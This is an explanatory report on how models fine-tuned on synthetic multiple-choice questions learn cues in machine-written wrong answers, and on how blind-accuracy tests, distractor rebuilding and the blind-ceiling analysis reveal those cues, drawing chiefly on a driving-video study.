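# Fine-tuning on synthetic multiple-choice data: how models learn cues in the wrong answers instead of the intended skill

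## What does it mean to answer a question without seeing what it is about?

Multiple-choice question answering is a standard format for training and testing AI models. The model receives a video, image or passage of text, with a question about it and a short list of possible answers, and has to pick the right one. Researchers like the format because a program can mark the answers, but a model can sometimes pick the right answer from clues in the list, without using the video, image or passage.

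An invented example gives the parts their names. It follows the kind of question that Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), of the self-driving car company Zoox, describe in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. The model watches ten seconds of traffic from above and then reads:

> What does the white van do in this clip?
> A. It makes a U-turn.
> B. It moves from the parking lane into the driving lane.
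> C. It stops at a red light.
> D. It steers around a parked lorry.

The clip is the *input*, and the sentence about the van is the *question*. If the van pulled out of the parking lane, B is the *key*, the option the dataset marks as correct, and A, C and D are *distractors*, the wrong options.

A model that picks at random will be right 25% of the time here, which is the chance level. Adding distractors lowers it. *SUREON* (2026), a standard test set of questions about surgical videos, gives a chance level of 25% for three distractors and 14.3% for six. An accuracy of 40% is therefore below the chance level on a two-option test but four times the chance level on a ten-option one.

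### How models write the questions and then train on them

Writing thousands of such questions by hand is slow, and models now do much of the work. Kulgod and colleagues started with about 60,000 clips, each labelled with one vehicle's manoeuvre, such as "U-turn" or "reversing". They used Google's Gemini 2.5 to turn each label into a question and a key, with instructions to add nothing beyond the label. The same model then used the question, clip and key to write distractors that were meant to sound plausible but be wrong. *AutoDrive-QA* (2025), another driving benchmark, keeps the questions and answers from older open-ended datasets and adds only the distractors.

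The people who build these pipelines know that text alone can reveal the answer. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) uses a prompt with the stated goal of "Anti-Blind-Guessing" to have a model write two "highly misleading distractors". The model sees the correct answer while writing them. *ZoomGain* (2026) has several models try each question without the image and drops the question if all of them succeed too often. One of its three sources of distractors is the wrong answers that models gave without the image.

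The finished questions can serve as a test, as training data, or as both. Training usually means *supervised fine-tuning*: taking an existing model and training it further on example questions paired with their correct answers. *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* (2024) sets out the usual objective, which is to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input for example $i$ (clip, question and options), $y_i$ is the key, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The loss falls as the model gives the key a higher probability, regardless of whether that probability came from the clip or from the options.

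### Blind accuracy and the blind gap

Researchers test how much a model needs the input, the material a question is about, by removing it. *Full accuracy* is the share of questions the model answers correctly when given the input, question and options. *Blind accuracy* is the share it answers correctly from the question and options alone. The *blind gap* is full accuracy minus blind accuracy, for the same model on the same questions.

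On *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about road safety, fine-tuning had the effect builders hope for, as nearly all of the improvement depended on seeing the images. A seven-billion-parameter model's blind score rose only from 39.7% to 40.5%, while its score on the image questions with the images present rose from 62.4% to 72.9%. The gap between the two scores grew from about 23 points to about 32.

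How the experimenter withholds the input also affects the result. Kulgod and colleagues set the video signal to zero. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) left the image out without saying so, and the models they tested often described an image that was not there. When the researchers instead told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Low accuracy without the input under one procedure is therefore weak evidence that the text contains no clues to the answer.

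### Three routes to a right answer

Before any fine-tuning, the WaymoQA model scored almost 15 points above chance when tested blind. Simple rules, such as always picking the same letter or counting digits, scored only 23.4% to 26.0% on the same data, so they do not explain the model's score. Blind success generally comes from world knowledge, a habit of choosing one position, or cues in the options, and each calls for a different response.

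World knowledge is the most harmless of these. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example of a question that asks how tall the refrigerator in a picture is. Most refrigerators are about 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model can give a good answer without measuring anything. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual illusions, has a more extreme case. Random choice would score 29% on average, but a model with its vision disabled scored 88% on the motion illusions, presumably because a picture that seems to move is actually still.

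A model with a position bias favours certain places in the list of options, whatever the options say. In *Addressing Blind Guessing*, Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) gave video models black frames, empty questions, or a list of identical options. An unbiased model would have spread its choices evenly, but Video-LLaMA strongly favoured the second option and rarely chose any after the third.

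A habit of favoring certain answer positions can look like skill. If a model picks slot $j$ a fraction $q_j$ of the time, and the correct answer is there in a fraction $k_j$ of the questions, the habit alone gives an accuracy of $\sum_j q_j k_j$. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, calculated this for an exam for Ukrainian judges. The exam has no separate input, so he hid the question and showed only the options. The small model Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of the items and scored 29.2%. The correct answer was A in 29% of them, and the habit alone predicts a score of 28.7%. If the correct answer appears equally often in each of four slots, every $k_j$ is a quarter and the sum is exactly 25%, however lopsided the habit, so balancing the positions prevents the habit from raising accuracy above chance.

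Balancing does not remove *option cues*, which are regularities in the wording of the options, or in how they relate to one another, that help identify the key without the input. Suppose that the model that wrote the van question tends to include a reason in its distractors ("it stops at a red light to let a cyclist pass") but not in the key. Nobody would notice this from reading that one question, but a model trained on 50,000 questions could learn to use it as a rule. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) makes the general point that people reason about examples one at a time, while models can discover patterns that recur across a whole dataset.

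The clearest evidence that models learn option cues comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025). In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on lists of answer options without the questions, then tested it on new lists. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with ten options per question, the model scored 41%, compared with 23% before fine-tuning and 10% for chance. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about images, it scored 51% without the images or the questions.

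From here on, this report is about option cues that a model picks up in fine-tuning. The other routes matter mainly as rival explanations that an experiment has to exclude. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), a study of language models that saw only the options, considers two more of these explanations: whether a model has memorised the test item, and whether it can guess the missing question from the options.

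### History: language priors and hypothesis-only models, 2016 to 2019

Visual question answering, where a model answers free-form questions about photographs, had this problem before models were used to write questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because people had written them while looking at the picture and tended to ask about things that were in it. A model that read only the question scored 48.2%, against 54.4% to 60.4% for three models that also had the image. For as many questions as they could, the researchers then collected a second, similar image that changed the answer, so that a model without the images would get at least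 one of the two wrong. The question-only model fell to 41.4% on this balanced set. The change only partly removed the bias. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) found that "2" was still the right answer to 27% of the "how many" questions in the new training data.

A similar discovery followed in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the pairs correctly in the SNLI dataset, where always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. They traced this to the crowd workers who had written the hypotheses. Workers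 often used words like "nobody" and "no" when asked for a contradiction, and added a purpose or a cause when asked for something that might be true. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and on six of them scored higher than always giving the most common label would have.

### What changed when models began to write the distractors

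In both of those cases the patterns came from people and linked a question or a sentence to an answer. A multiple-choice question also lets a model compare the key with the distractors, which may have been written in different ways. When a model writes the distractors, its habits of phrasing appear throughout the dataset. *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next, had this problem. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) later found in *HellaSwag* that a model could usually tell the real ending from the machine-written ones without seeing the story.

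General-purpose models can now write distractors on request in any field, and they often write the correct answer too. Switching to a different model may not help much, because *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different language models resembled one another and mostly did not resemble human-written ones.

Chandak and colleagues think the trend toward using models to write multiple-choice questions is making it easier to answer from the options alone, and their results are consistent with this. On MMLU, which draws on human examinations and has four options, their options-only model scored 39%, or 14 points above chance. On MMLU-Pro, which extends MMLU to ten options with extra distractors by GPT-4 Turbo, the same method scored 31 points above chance. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model, it scored 61%. These are not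 controlled comparisons, because the datasets differ in more than who wrote the distractors. Kulgod and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. When they removed the video from their driving questions, a small fine-tuned model kept most of its accuracy.

### A flaw in the training data and a flaw in the test

When a question gives its answer away, a model trained on it learns the wrong thing, and a model tested on it can get a high score for the wrong reason, however well it was trained. Brown and colleagues call the first a training failure and the second an evaluation failure. The usual way to catch a training failure is to test the model on data with a different distribution. VQA-CP, for example, rearranges the visual question answering data so that the answers that go with each type of question differ between the training and test halves. A model that has only learned the common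 answers therefore does badly.

An evaluation can fail even when the models have had no special training. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks and found that, on average, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with no images. This does not prove that the models ignore images when they have them. Chandak and colleagues likewise concede that a model that could use a shortcut in the answer options may not do so when it sees the whole question. Some benchmark builders conclude that an unused shortcut is harmless. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42, who co-wrote the Chandak study, replies that once people start optimising for a benchmark, they will find the easiest way to raise the score. This argument is persuasive for fine-tuning, which is exactly that kind of optimisation.

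The distinction also helps with a disagreement about world knowledge. Poliak and colleagues were inclined to excuse a model that did well by using background knowledge, and objected only to irregularities learned from the dataset. Brown and colleagues consider a pattern's origin irrelevant. If the pattern lets a model answer a question in a vision test without the image, the test has failed on that question. This seems right for tests. For training data, the origin still matters, because the usual height of a refrigerator will still be true in the next dataset, while a pattern in one generator's phrasing may not hold there.

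When training and test questions come from a single synthetic source, both sets can contain the same cues. Suppose a builder generates the questions, sets some aside at random as a test, and trains a model on the rest. The model has not seen the test questions, so it cannot have memorised them, but it can still answer them using the cues it learned in training. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) warned that such a test overstates results.

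Brown and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning a video model on 10,000 questions made by the same procedure as VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video. The model's accuracy rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with every image removed. On the held-out test, it beat the leading multimodal models and, by more than ten percent on average, human radiologists. Some of that performance may reflect medical knowledge, such as which findings are common, rather than cues in the options. The result still shows that holding out test questions does not stop a model from answering them without the images when they come from the same source as the training questions.

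Umapathi (2026), in *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026*, observed the two flaws separately by studying position bias, which is easier to count than wording bias. In the validation set of a competition on long first-person videos, always answering C scored 63.4%. He trained a small model on larger models' worked answers to the competition's questions, then gave it 500 questions that people had written for another dataset, where C was right 27% of the time. The model chose C on 40% of them, up from 19% before training. He also trained a version on shuffled options. A second pass through the training data lowered that version's accuracy by 4.3 points on test questions with balanced answer positions, but raised it on the skewed ones.

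## How can a model score 94% and lose almost nothing when the video is removed?

A model can learn to rely heavily on cues in machine-written distractors, as the driving study by Kulgod and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned a small model on questions Gemini wrote about traffic clips, and it answered 93.8% of the held-out questions correctly. With a blank video, it still scored 91.9% on the questions whose options were all manoeuvres. The researchers then replaced the distractors but kept the clips, questions and correct answers. A model trained on the revised questions scored 27.9% on the same kind of blind test, where chance is 25%.

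### The clips, the labels and the checks

A program labelled the manoeuvre of one chosen road user in each overhead clip by applying rules to its movement along and across the road. The 12 manoeuvres included reversing, changing lane and going around an obstacle, and each accounted for about 8.3% of the clips. A second program then searched for clips in which the chosen road user did not appear and relabelled them "agent not visible". After this, 18.8% of the clips had that label, and each manoeuvre accounted for 6% to 8%.

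Balancing the labels stops a model from scoring high by always choosing the same manoeuvre, but it balances only the correct answers. Gemini picked the other options, and nothing required it to use each manoeuvre equally often as a wrong answer.

The researchers held back 1,796 of the 59,940 clips for testing. They confirmed that the correct answer appeared about equally often in each position, and they read a random subset of the questions to rule out obvious giveaways, such as jargon or wrong answers that stood out by their length. Expert labellers answered 360 of the test questions, scoring 88.7% on average and agreeing with one another 93.9% of the time. On their own, these checks would have given good reason to think the questions were sound.

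### Off-the-shelf models found only a weak cue

Kulgod and colleagues next gave three off-the-shelf models the questions and options without the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7%, and Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, 29.6%. If the test used all the held-out questions, luck would typically move a score by only about one point, so even the lowest score is probably above chance. Still, someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the text helped a little and that a high score depended mostly on the video.

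Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest, had also written the distractors. Kulgod and colleagues take this as a sign that the distractors contain patterns specific to that model. Other research makes this plausible. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studied machine translation, found that benchmarks written by a model systematically favour that model. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally scored better on benchmarks they had generated themselves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably also the most capable of the three models in the driving study, and a more capable model might be better at spotting patterns in any generator's distractors. Telling the two explanations apart would require a second set of distractors from a different generator.

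### The same test after fine-tuning

Kulgod and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, which has two billion parameters. They updated only its language part and froze both the vision encoder, which turns the frames into numbers that the language part can use, and the layers that connect the two. Training took 20 hours on eight Nvidia B200 processors.

With the video, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 93.8%, above the human labellers' 88.7%. The researchers suggest that the human sample may have been too small, that the text may have given answers away, or that the model may have learned patterns in wrong labels. Sample size is the weakest explanation, because the standard error on 360 questions is about 1.7 points and the difference is five. Cues in the text could also help the model match wrong labels. If the labelling program mistook a lane change for a turn, a person watching the clip would choose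 the lane change and be marked wrong, while a model that recognised the labelled answer by its wording would be marked right.

For the blind test, the researchers set the video signal to zero and divided the test questions according to the role of the "agent not visible" option, because that option is true of a blank video. A model that responds only to the empty screen gets every question right where the option is the correct answer and every question wrong where it is a distractor, without using any cue. The 25% comparison is right only for questions without the option, where the model must choose between manoeuvres it cannot see. If the questions were pooled, and the test set had the same share of "not visible" correct answers as the full data, a model using no cue could score anywhere from 19% to 39% overall, depending on how often the option appeared as a distractor.

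| Distractors | Qwen2-VL-2B | With video, all questions | Blind, "not visible" is the key | Blind, "not visible" is a distractor | Blind, "not visible" is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | Off the shelf | 29.2% | 17.5% | 32.2% | 23.4% |
| Written by Gemini | Fine-tuned | 93.8% | 99.7% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| Keys from other clips | Off the shelf | 24.4% | 12.9% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
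| Keys from other clips | Fine-tuned | 75.7% | 100% | 0.2% | 27.9% |

On Gemini's questions without the "not visible" option, the model's blind score was 23.4% before fine-tuning, slightly below chance, and 91.9% after. So the model showed no sign of using the cue on these questions before training.

The 93.8% accuracy with the video covers the whole test, but the 91.9% without it covers only part, so the two-point difference between them is not a reliable measure of the blind gap. Kulgod and colleagues do not give accuracy with the video for that part alone, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the blind gap there is at most about eight points. They also do not give a blind score for the whole test. If "not visible" is the correct answer to 18.8% of the test questions, their three blind scores imply an overall blind score between 71% and 93%.

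The questions that did offer "not visible" provide separate evidence of a cue. The video was blank for all of them, yet the fine-tuned model chose "not visible" on 99.7% of the questions where it was the key and on at most 35% of those where it was a distractor. The model could therefore often tell from the text alone whether the road user had been in the original clip.

### Replacing the distractors

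For the second version of the data, Kulgod and colleagues took the wrong answers from other clips' correct answers instead of asking Gemini to write them. For a clip of a U-turn, they would randomly pick three other labels, such as reversing, lane change and stopped. For each label, they took the correct answer Gemini had written for a clip with that label and changed the name of the road user to match the new question. Every option was now a sentence that Gemini had written as a correct answer. This method suits the task because all the clips share one short list of possible answers.

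The off-the-shelf models' blind scores fell to between 19.9% and 21.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost its lead. These scores are below chance, perhaps because off-the-shelf models tend to avoid "agent not visible". A model that never chose it would miss every question where it is the correct answer, and could fall to about 20% overall by guessing on the rest. The same tendency may explain why the off-the-shelf Qwen2-VL-2B scored 32.2% on Gemini's questions when "not visible" was a wrong option, since ruling out one wrong option and guessing among the other three gives the correct answer a third of the time.

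The fine-tuned model's results changed much more. In their January 2026 summary, Kulgod and colleagues report that the new distractors cut its blind accuracy from 66.9 points above chance to 2.9 on questions without the "not visible" option. The clips, questions, keys and training method were the same in both versions, so the distractors are the only plausible cause of such a large difference.

The remaining 2.9 points are hard to interpret. A manoeuvre is the correct answer to at most about 1,460 test questions, so the standard error is at least 1.1 points. However, three other models the researchers trained on the rebuilt data scored between 29.5% and 30.4% on these questions, so a weak cue may have survived.

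With the video, the model trained on the rebuilt data scored 75.7%, 18 points below the first model. Some of that drop is probably from questions the first model had answered using the text. The exact share is unknown, because the two tests have different wrong answers and one set may be harder to rule out by watching the video. The score is still well above the off-the-shelf model's 24.4% on the same questions, and the text alone cannot account for it, so the model had learned something about reading overhead video even with its vision encoder frozen. When the researchers unfroze the encoder and also dropped the options from some of the training questions, accuracy with the video rose to 92.1%.

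The experiment does not identify the cue. Replacing Gemini's distractors changed both their wording and which manoeuvres appeared together in a list, and either could have revealed the correct answer. Kulgod and colleagues suggest comparing word frequencies and measuring how similar the options are to one another, but they did not do either.

### A blank video is not a neutral input

With a blank video, the fine-tuned model scored 100% on the rebuilt questions where "not visible" was the correct answer and 0.2% on those where it was a distractor. Both scores arose because the model chose "agent not visible" almost every time it was an option. About 11,000 training clips had taught it to give that answer when the road user was missing, and a blank video has no road users in it. Unlike the model trained on Gemini's distractors, it had not learned to tell from the text when that answer would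 be marked wrong.

Off-the-shelf models rarely respond to a blank video in this way. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) asked six models about the steps in cooking videos but showed them only ten seconds of black frames (*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*). The correct choice was an option to decline to answer, which people always chose. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 9.3% of the time, and GPT-5-nano, the best of the six, chose it 56.8% of the time. Across this and two related tests, most of the models' wrong answers were the ones that the usual order of a recipe would suggest.

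A model may also default to one answer when the input is blank, for reasons unrelated to cues in the text. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) gave off-the-shelf models overhead frames from a driving simulator and asked them to choose an action. On real frames, Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to stop when the vehicle ahead was close and to choose other actions when it was further away. It also chose to stop on every trial with a plain grey image, random noise or no image (144 trials each). On a test where stopping was usually correct, that default would produce a high blind score even if the options contained no cue.

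How the visual input is removed can also affect a model's answers. De Curtò and colleagues found that a small model, SmolVLM, chose the same action for a grey image as for the real frame 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time when it was given no image. Kulgod and colleagues used both kinds of procedure, withholding the video from the off-the-shelf models in their first test and zeroing it for Qwen2-VL-2B. This difference cannot explain their main result, because the off-the-shelf and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-2B both received zeroed video and scored 23.4% and 91.9% respectively. However, it makes the 29.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B not strictly comparable with the 91.9%.

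A model also needs very little from the video to detect a blank screen. In the simulator study, MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose to stop on every blank input and never on a real frame, but with real frames it chose to slow down 142 times out of 144, whatever was on the road. The 100% and 0.2% in the driving study therefore show only that the model can distinguish an empty video from a full one. The 75.7% it scored with the video present is better evidence that it uses the content.

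### The "shuffled" score

Kulgod and colleagues also report a "shuffled" score for each model but never define it. It cannot be plain accuracy with the options in a new order, because the off-the-shelf Qwen2-VL-2B scored 6.5%, far below chance.

Kulgod and colleagues cite *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), whose driving benchmark asks each question once per answer option, with the correct answer in a different position each time. The model gets credit only if it picks the correct answer every time. With four options, a model that guessed at random each time would get credit for one question in 256, or 0.4%. Under this rule, Qwen2-VL-7B's score on the benchmark fell from 36.2% to 10.6%. Kulgod and colleagues almost certainly used the same rule, since they say a blind model should score close to zero because it is likely to miss at least one of the four versions.

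A score that counts a question as correct only if the model finds the key in all four positions helps to rule out position as the cue. Under this rule, the model trained on Gemini's distractors fell only from 93.8% to 89.0%. The measure is less useful for judging blind models, because it rewards consistency as well as knowledge. A model that had no idea which option was correct, but always picked the same one by its wording, would still score about 25%.

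### How far the result extends

Kulgod and colleagues say limited resources kept them to one small model and one task, and they list a single random seed. They also note that Gemini may have had little exposure to overhead video, which may have produced the patterns in its text. A generator that could follow the clips better might write distractors with weaker cues, so they recommend repeating the experiment with more familiar kinds of video.

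There is good evidence that the problem is not limited to small models. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned seven video models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on clips of people handling objects. They first removed every question that a filter model answered correctly three times in a row without the video. Accuracy without the video still rose by at least 20 points in all seven models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it rose from 19.3% to 49.8%, while accuracy with the video rose from 49.1% to 89.6%.

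These distractors came from the dataset's own fixed list of action descriptions, such as moving something left instead of right, so the study does not show what larger models would do with Gemini's wrong answers. The effect was also milder than in the driving study. The blind gap grew from about 30 points to 40, so the model learned to use the video better while also learning to answer without it.

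Shin and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Perception Test, a separate benchmark with different videos and differently written options. With the video, it scored 61.1%, the same as before fine-tuning, but its blind score had risen from 21.3% to 38.3%. In the driving study, Kulgod and colleagues tested each model only on questions built in the same way as its training data. They did not test the model trained on Gemini's distractors on the rebuilt questions, which would have shown how much it had learned about driving manoeuvres while it was learning the cue.

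## Why do automatically written wrong answers give the right one away?

In the driving study by Kulgod and colleagues, Gemini made each key by rewording a label but invented the first set of distractors. Similarly, in most automatic pipelines, the key comes from a label, a transcript or a person, while the distractors come from a model prompted to write convincing mistakes. Two processes with different aims rarely produce text with the same statistics, and any difference can help identify the key.

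Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, define distractor generation as a task that takes a question $Q$ and its key $A$ and returns distractors $d_1, \dots, d_N$. A language model with parameters $\phi$ writes them with probability

$$p_\phi(d_1,\dots,d_N \mid Q, A) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\phi(d_t \mid d_1,\dots,d_{t-1}, Q, A)$$

Each distractor depends on the key and on the distractors before it. The key came first and depends on none of them.

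A model asked for a plausible but false answer can also fail in two ways. A distractor too close to the key may be true, and one too far from it will be implausible. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check benchmarks against 19 rules that educators follow when they write questions. Implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, which has extra distractors written by a model, and distractors that were actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and the model had added "does not change" as a wrong answer.

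### The best possible score without the input

Imagine a test-taker who cannot see the input but has studied an unlimited number of questions from the same source. For a new question $q$ with options $o_1, \dots, o_n$, this test-taker knows the probability that each option is the key. The best strategy is to choose the option with the highest probability, and the chance of being right is then that probability. The average over all questions is the *blind ceiling*, the highest blind accuracy that any strategy can reach:

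$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_j P(K = j \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_n)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the position of the key. Suppose that in half of a set of four-option questions, one option has a 70% chance of being the key and the other three have 10% each. In the other half, each option has a 25% chance. The blind ceiling is the average of 70% and 25%, or 47.5%.

The $n$ probabilities add up to one, so the largest is never below $1/n$, and the ceiling is never below chance. It equals chance only if all the probabilities are $1/n$ for every list of options that occurs. If the builder shuffles the options, each position is equally likely to hold the key before anyone reads them, and Bayes' rule gives

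$$P(K=j \mid q, o_1,\dots,o_n) = \frac{P(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid q, K=j)}{\sum_i P(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid q, K=i)}$$

These probabilities are all equal exactly when $P(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid q, K=j)$ is the same for every $j$. This means the process that made the list was equally likely to produce it whichever option was the key. Options with this property are called *exchangeable*, and the blind ceiling equals chance exactly when the options have it.

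This condition requires the key and the distractors to look the same to someone without the input, both individually and in how they relate to one another, but the distractors need not be plausible. World knowledge can also break the condition, because a refrigerator is more likely to be 170 cm tall than 20 cm tall, whoever wrote the options. A ceiling above chance therefore doesn't prove that there is an option cue. Any blind score on a large enough test gives a lower limit for the ceiling, so the 91.9% in the driving study means that a nearly perfect blind strategy existed for those questions.

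The best guess has a simple form if the distractors are independent of the key and of one another, given the question. Let $p(o)$ be the probability that option $o$ appears as a key and $r(o)$ the probability that it appears as a distractor. If option $j$ is the key, the probability of the whole list is $p(o_j)$ multiplied by $r(o_i)$ for every other option. This can also be written as

$$\frac{p(o_j)}{r(o_j)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} r(o_i)$$

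The product on the right is the same for every $j$, so the best guess is the option with the highest ratio of key probability to distractor probability. This may not be the most common key. An answer that is often right is still a poor guess if it is a distractor even more often. The ceiling equals chance only if the ratio is one for every option.

### A weak cue: length

Suppose 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong answers are long, and length is the only clue. A correct answer is then twice as likely as a wrong one to be long (0.8/0.4 = 2) and a third as likely to be short (0.2/0.6 = 1/3). The best strategy is to pick a long option at random, or any option at random if none are long.

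With four options there are three distractors. If the key is long, the chance of picking it depends on how many distractors are long too:

| Long distractors | Probability | Chance of picking the key | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.216 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 1/2 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 1/3 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 1/4 | 0.016 |

The products add up to 0.544. If the key is short, the strategy succeeds only when all three distractors are short too, which has a probability of 0.216, and the random guess is right, which has a probability of 1/4. That gives 0.054. The overall accuracy is

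$$0.8 \times 0.544 + 0.2 \times 0.054 = 0.446$$

or 44.6%, against 25% for chance. With ten options the same strategy scores 19.9%, about twice the chance level, so extra distractors from the same source do not weaken the cue.

A reader would probably not notice this cue, because long distractors and short keys are both common. Several such cues can add up. Suppose that 80% of keys and 40% of distractors also contain a certain phrase, independently of their length. Keys are then four times as likely as distractors to be long and contain the phrase, and the best blind accuracy rises to 58.3%. A third cue of the same strength raises it to 67.2%.

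### A perfect cue that comparing words would miss

In one example, the correct answer is that a van turns left slowly before a junction. A model writes three wrong answers, each by changing a different detail of the correct one.

| Option | Direction | Speed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | left | slow | before the junction |
| Distractor | right | slow | before the junction |
| Distractor | left | fast | before the junction |
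| Distractor | left | slow | after the junction |

In every column, the correct answer's value appears three times and the alternative once. Someone who has never seen the clip can therefore find the correct answer, "left, slow, before the junction", by combining the most common value from each column. This works for every question built this way, so the highest possible score without seeing the clip is 100%.

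Comparing the words in keys and distractors would not reveal the problem. Suppose each of the eight possible descriptions is the key equally often. When the key has "left", two of its distractors keep "left" and one has "right", and when the key has "right", the numbers are reversed. Across the dataset, half of the keys and half of the distractors therefore have "left". The same holds for the other details, and even for whole descriptions, since each makes up one eighth of the keys and one eighth of the distractors. Looking at options one at a time therefore gives no help, because the cue is only in how the options relate to each other.

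Matching the length and vocabulary of keys and distractors therefore doesn't remove the cue, but a different set of options would. If the clip varies only in direction (left or right) and speed (slow or fast), the builder can offer all four combinations as options. Every option then has the same relation to the other three, and if each is the key equally often, a model that doesn't see the clip can score at most 25% on average.

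### The same strategy in human exams

People have used this strategy on exams for decades. White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, proposed that the options in some intelligence tests reveal the correct answer even without the question. They gave three rules for finding it, applied them to two tests, and ran an experiment that supported the idea.

A guide for question writers from UCNS, which certifies American doctors in branches of neurology, lists "convergence" as a flaw and gives an example. The question asks which form of a local anaesthetic works best, and from which side of the nerve membrane. Each option combines one form with one side:

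| Option | Form | Side of the membrane |
|---|---|---|
| A | anionic | inside |
| B | cationic | inside |
| C | cationic | outside |
| D | uncharged | inside |
| E | uncharged | outside |

A test-taker who knows nothing about anaesthetics can drop A, because "anionic" appears only once. "Inside" appears more often than "outside", which leaves B and D. Three of the five options involve a charge, so the test-taker chooses B, which is correct. UCNS attributes this flaw to writers who start with the correct answer and make the distractors by rearranging its parts. A model given the correct answer and asked for distractors works in the same order. NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns its question writers about the same flaw.

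When people write the distractors, the correct answer is not always the option that shares the most with the others. Smith (1998), in *Multiple-Choice Answers*, printed the options from five questions in an Ohio high school graduation test and invited readers to find the answers without the questions. One question asks for the hourly labour charge on a car repair. As in the van example, its distractors result from single mistakes, such as forgetting to subtract the cost of the parts. Another asks for a difference in rainfall and offers 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches. The whole numbers 2 and 3 each appear twice, but 7/8 is the only fraction that does, so a reader who picks the option that shares the most with the others would choose 3 7/8 or 2 7/8, when the correct answer is 2 5/8.

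Trained reviewers can reduce such flaws. In *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* (2016), Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues checked 1,143 questions from Spain's exam for doctors entering specialist training. Their checklist included flaws that help people guess, such as convergence and overlong keys. The share of questions with at least one of these flaws fell from 30% in 2009 to 20% in 2012 and 2013. Implausible options remained common, at 10% to 15% of questions.

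### Which cues have researchers found?

The right answer can stand out by being longer or shorter than the wrong ones. Exam writers tend to make it too long, which UCNS attributes partly to teachers adding explanations and caveats. Models that write false answers can make those too long instead. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined HaluEval QA, a set of true answers and machine-written false ones. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Someone who tried only picking the longest answer would score far below chance and might wrongly conclude that length didn't reveal the right answer.

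Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features: whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are, and how often they repeat. The classifier wasn't given the question. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

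The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA and 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with false versions written by a model. Results on human-written sets were mixed. The AUC was 0.715 on TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions, and only 0.509 on PIQA, where crowd workers described ways of doing everyday tasks.

On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, it was at least 0.578, and on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, 0.525. The two highest figures are for the datasets in which a model wrote the false answers and the true ones came from elsewhere. This pattern fits the explanation above, although the datasets also differ in subject and format.

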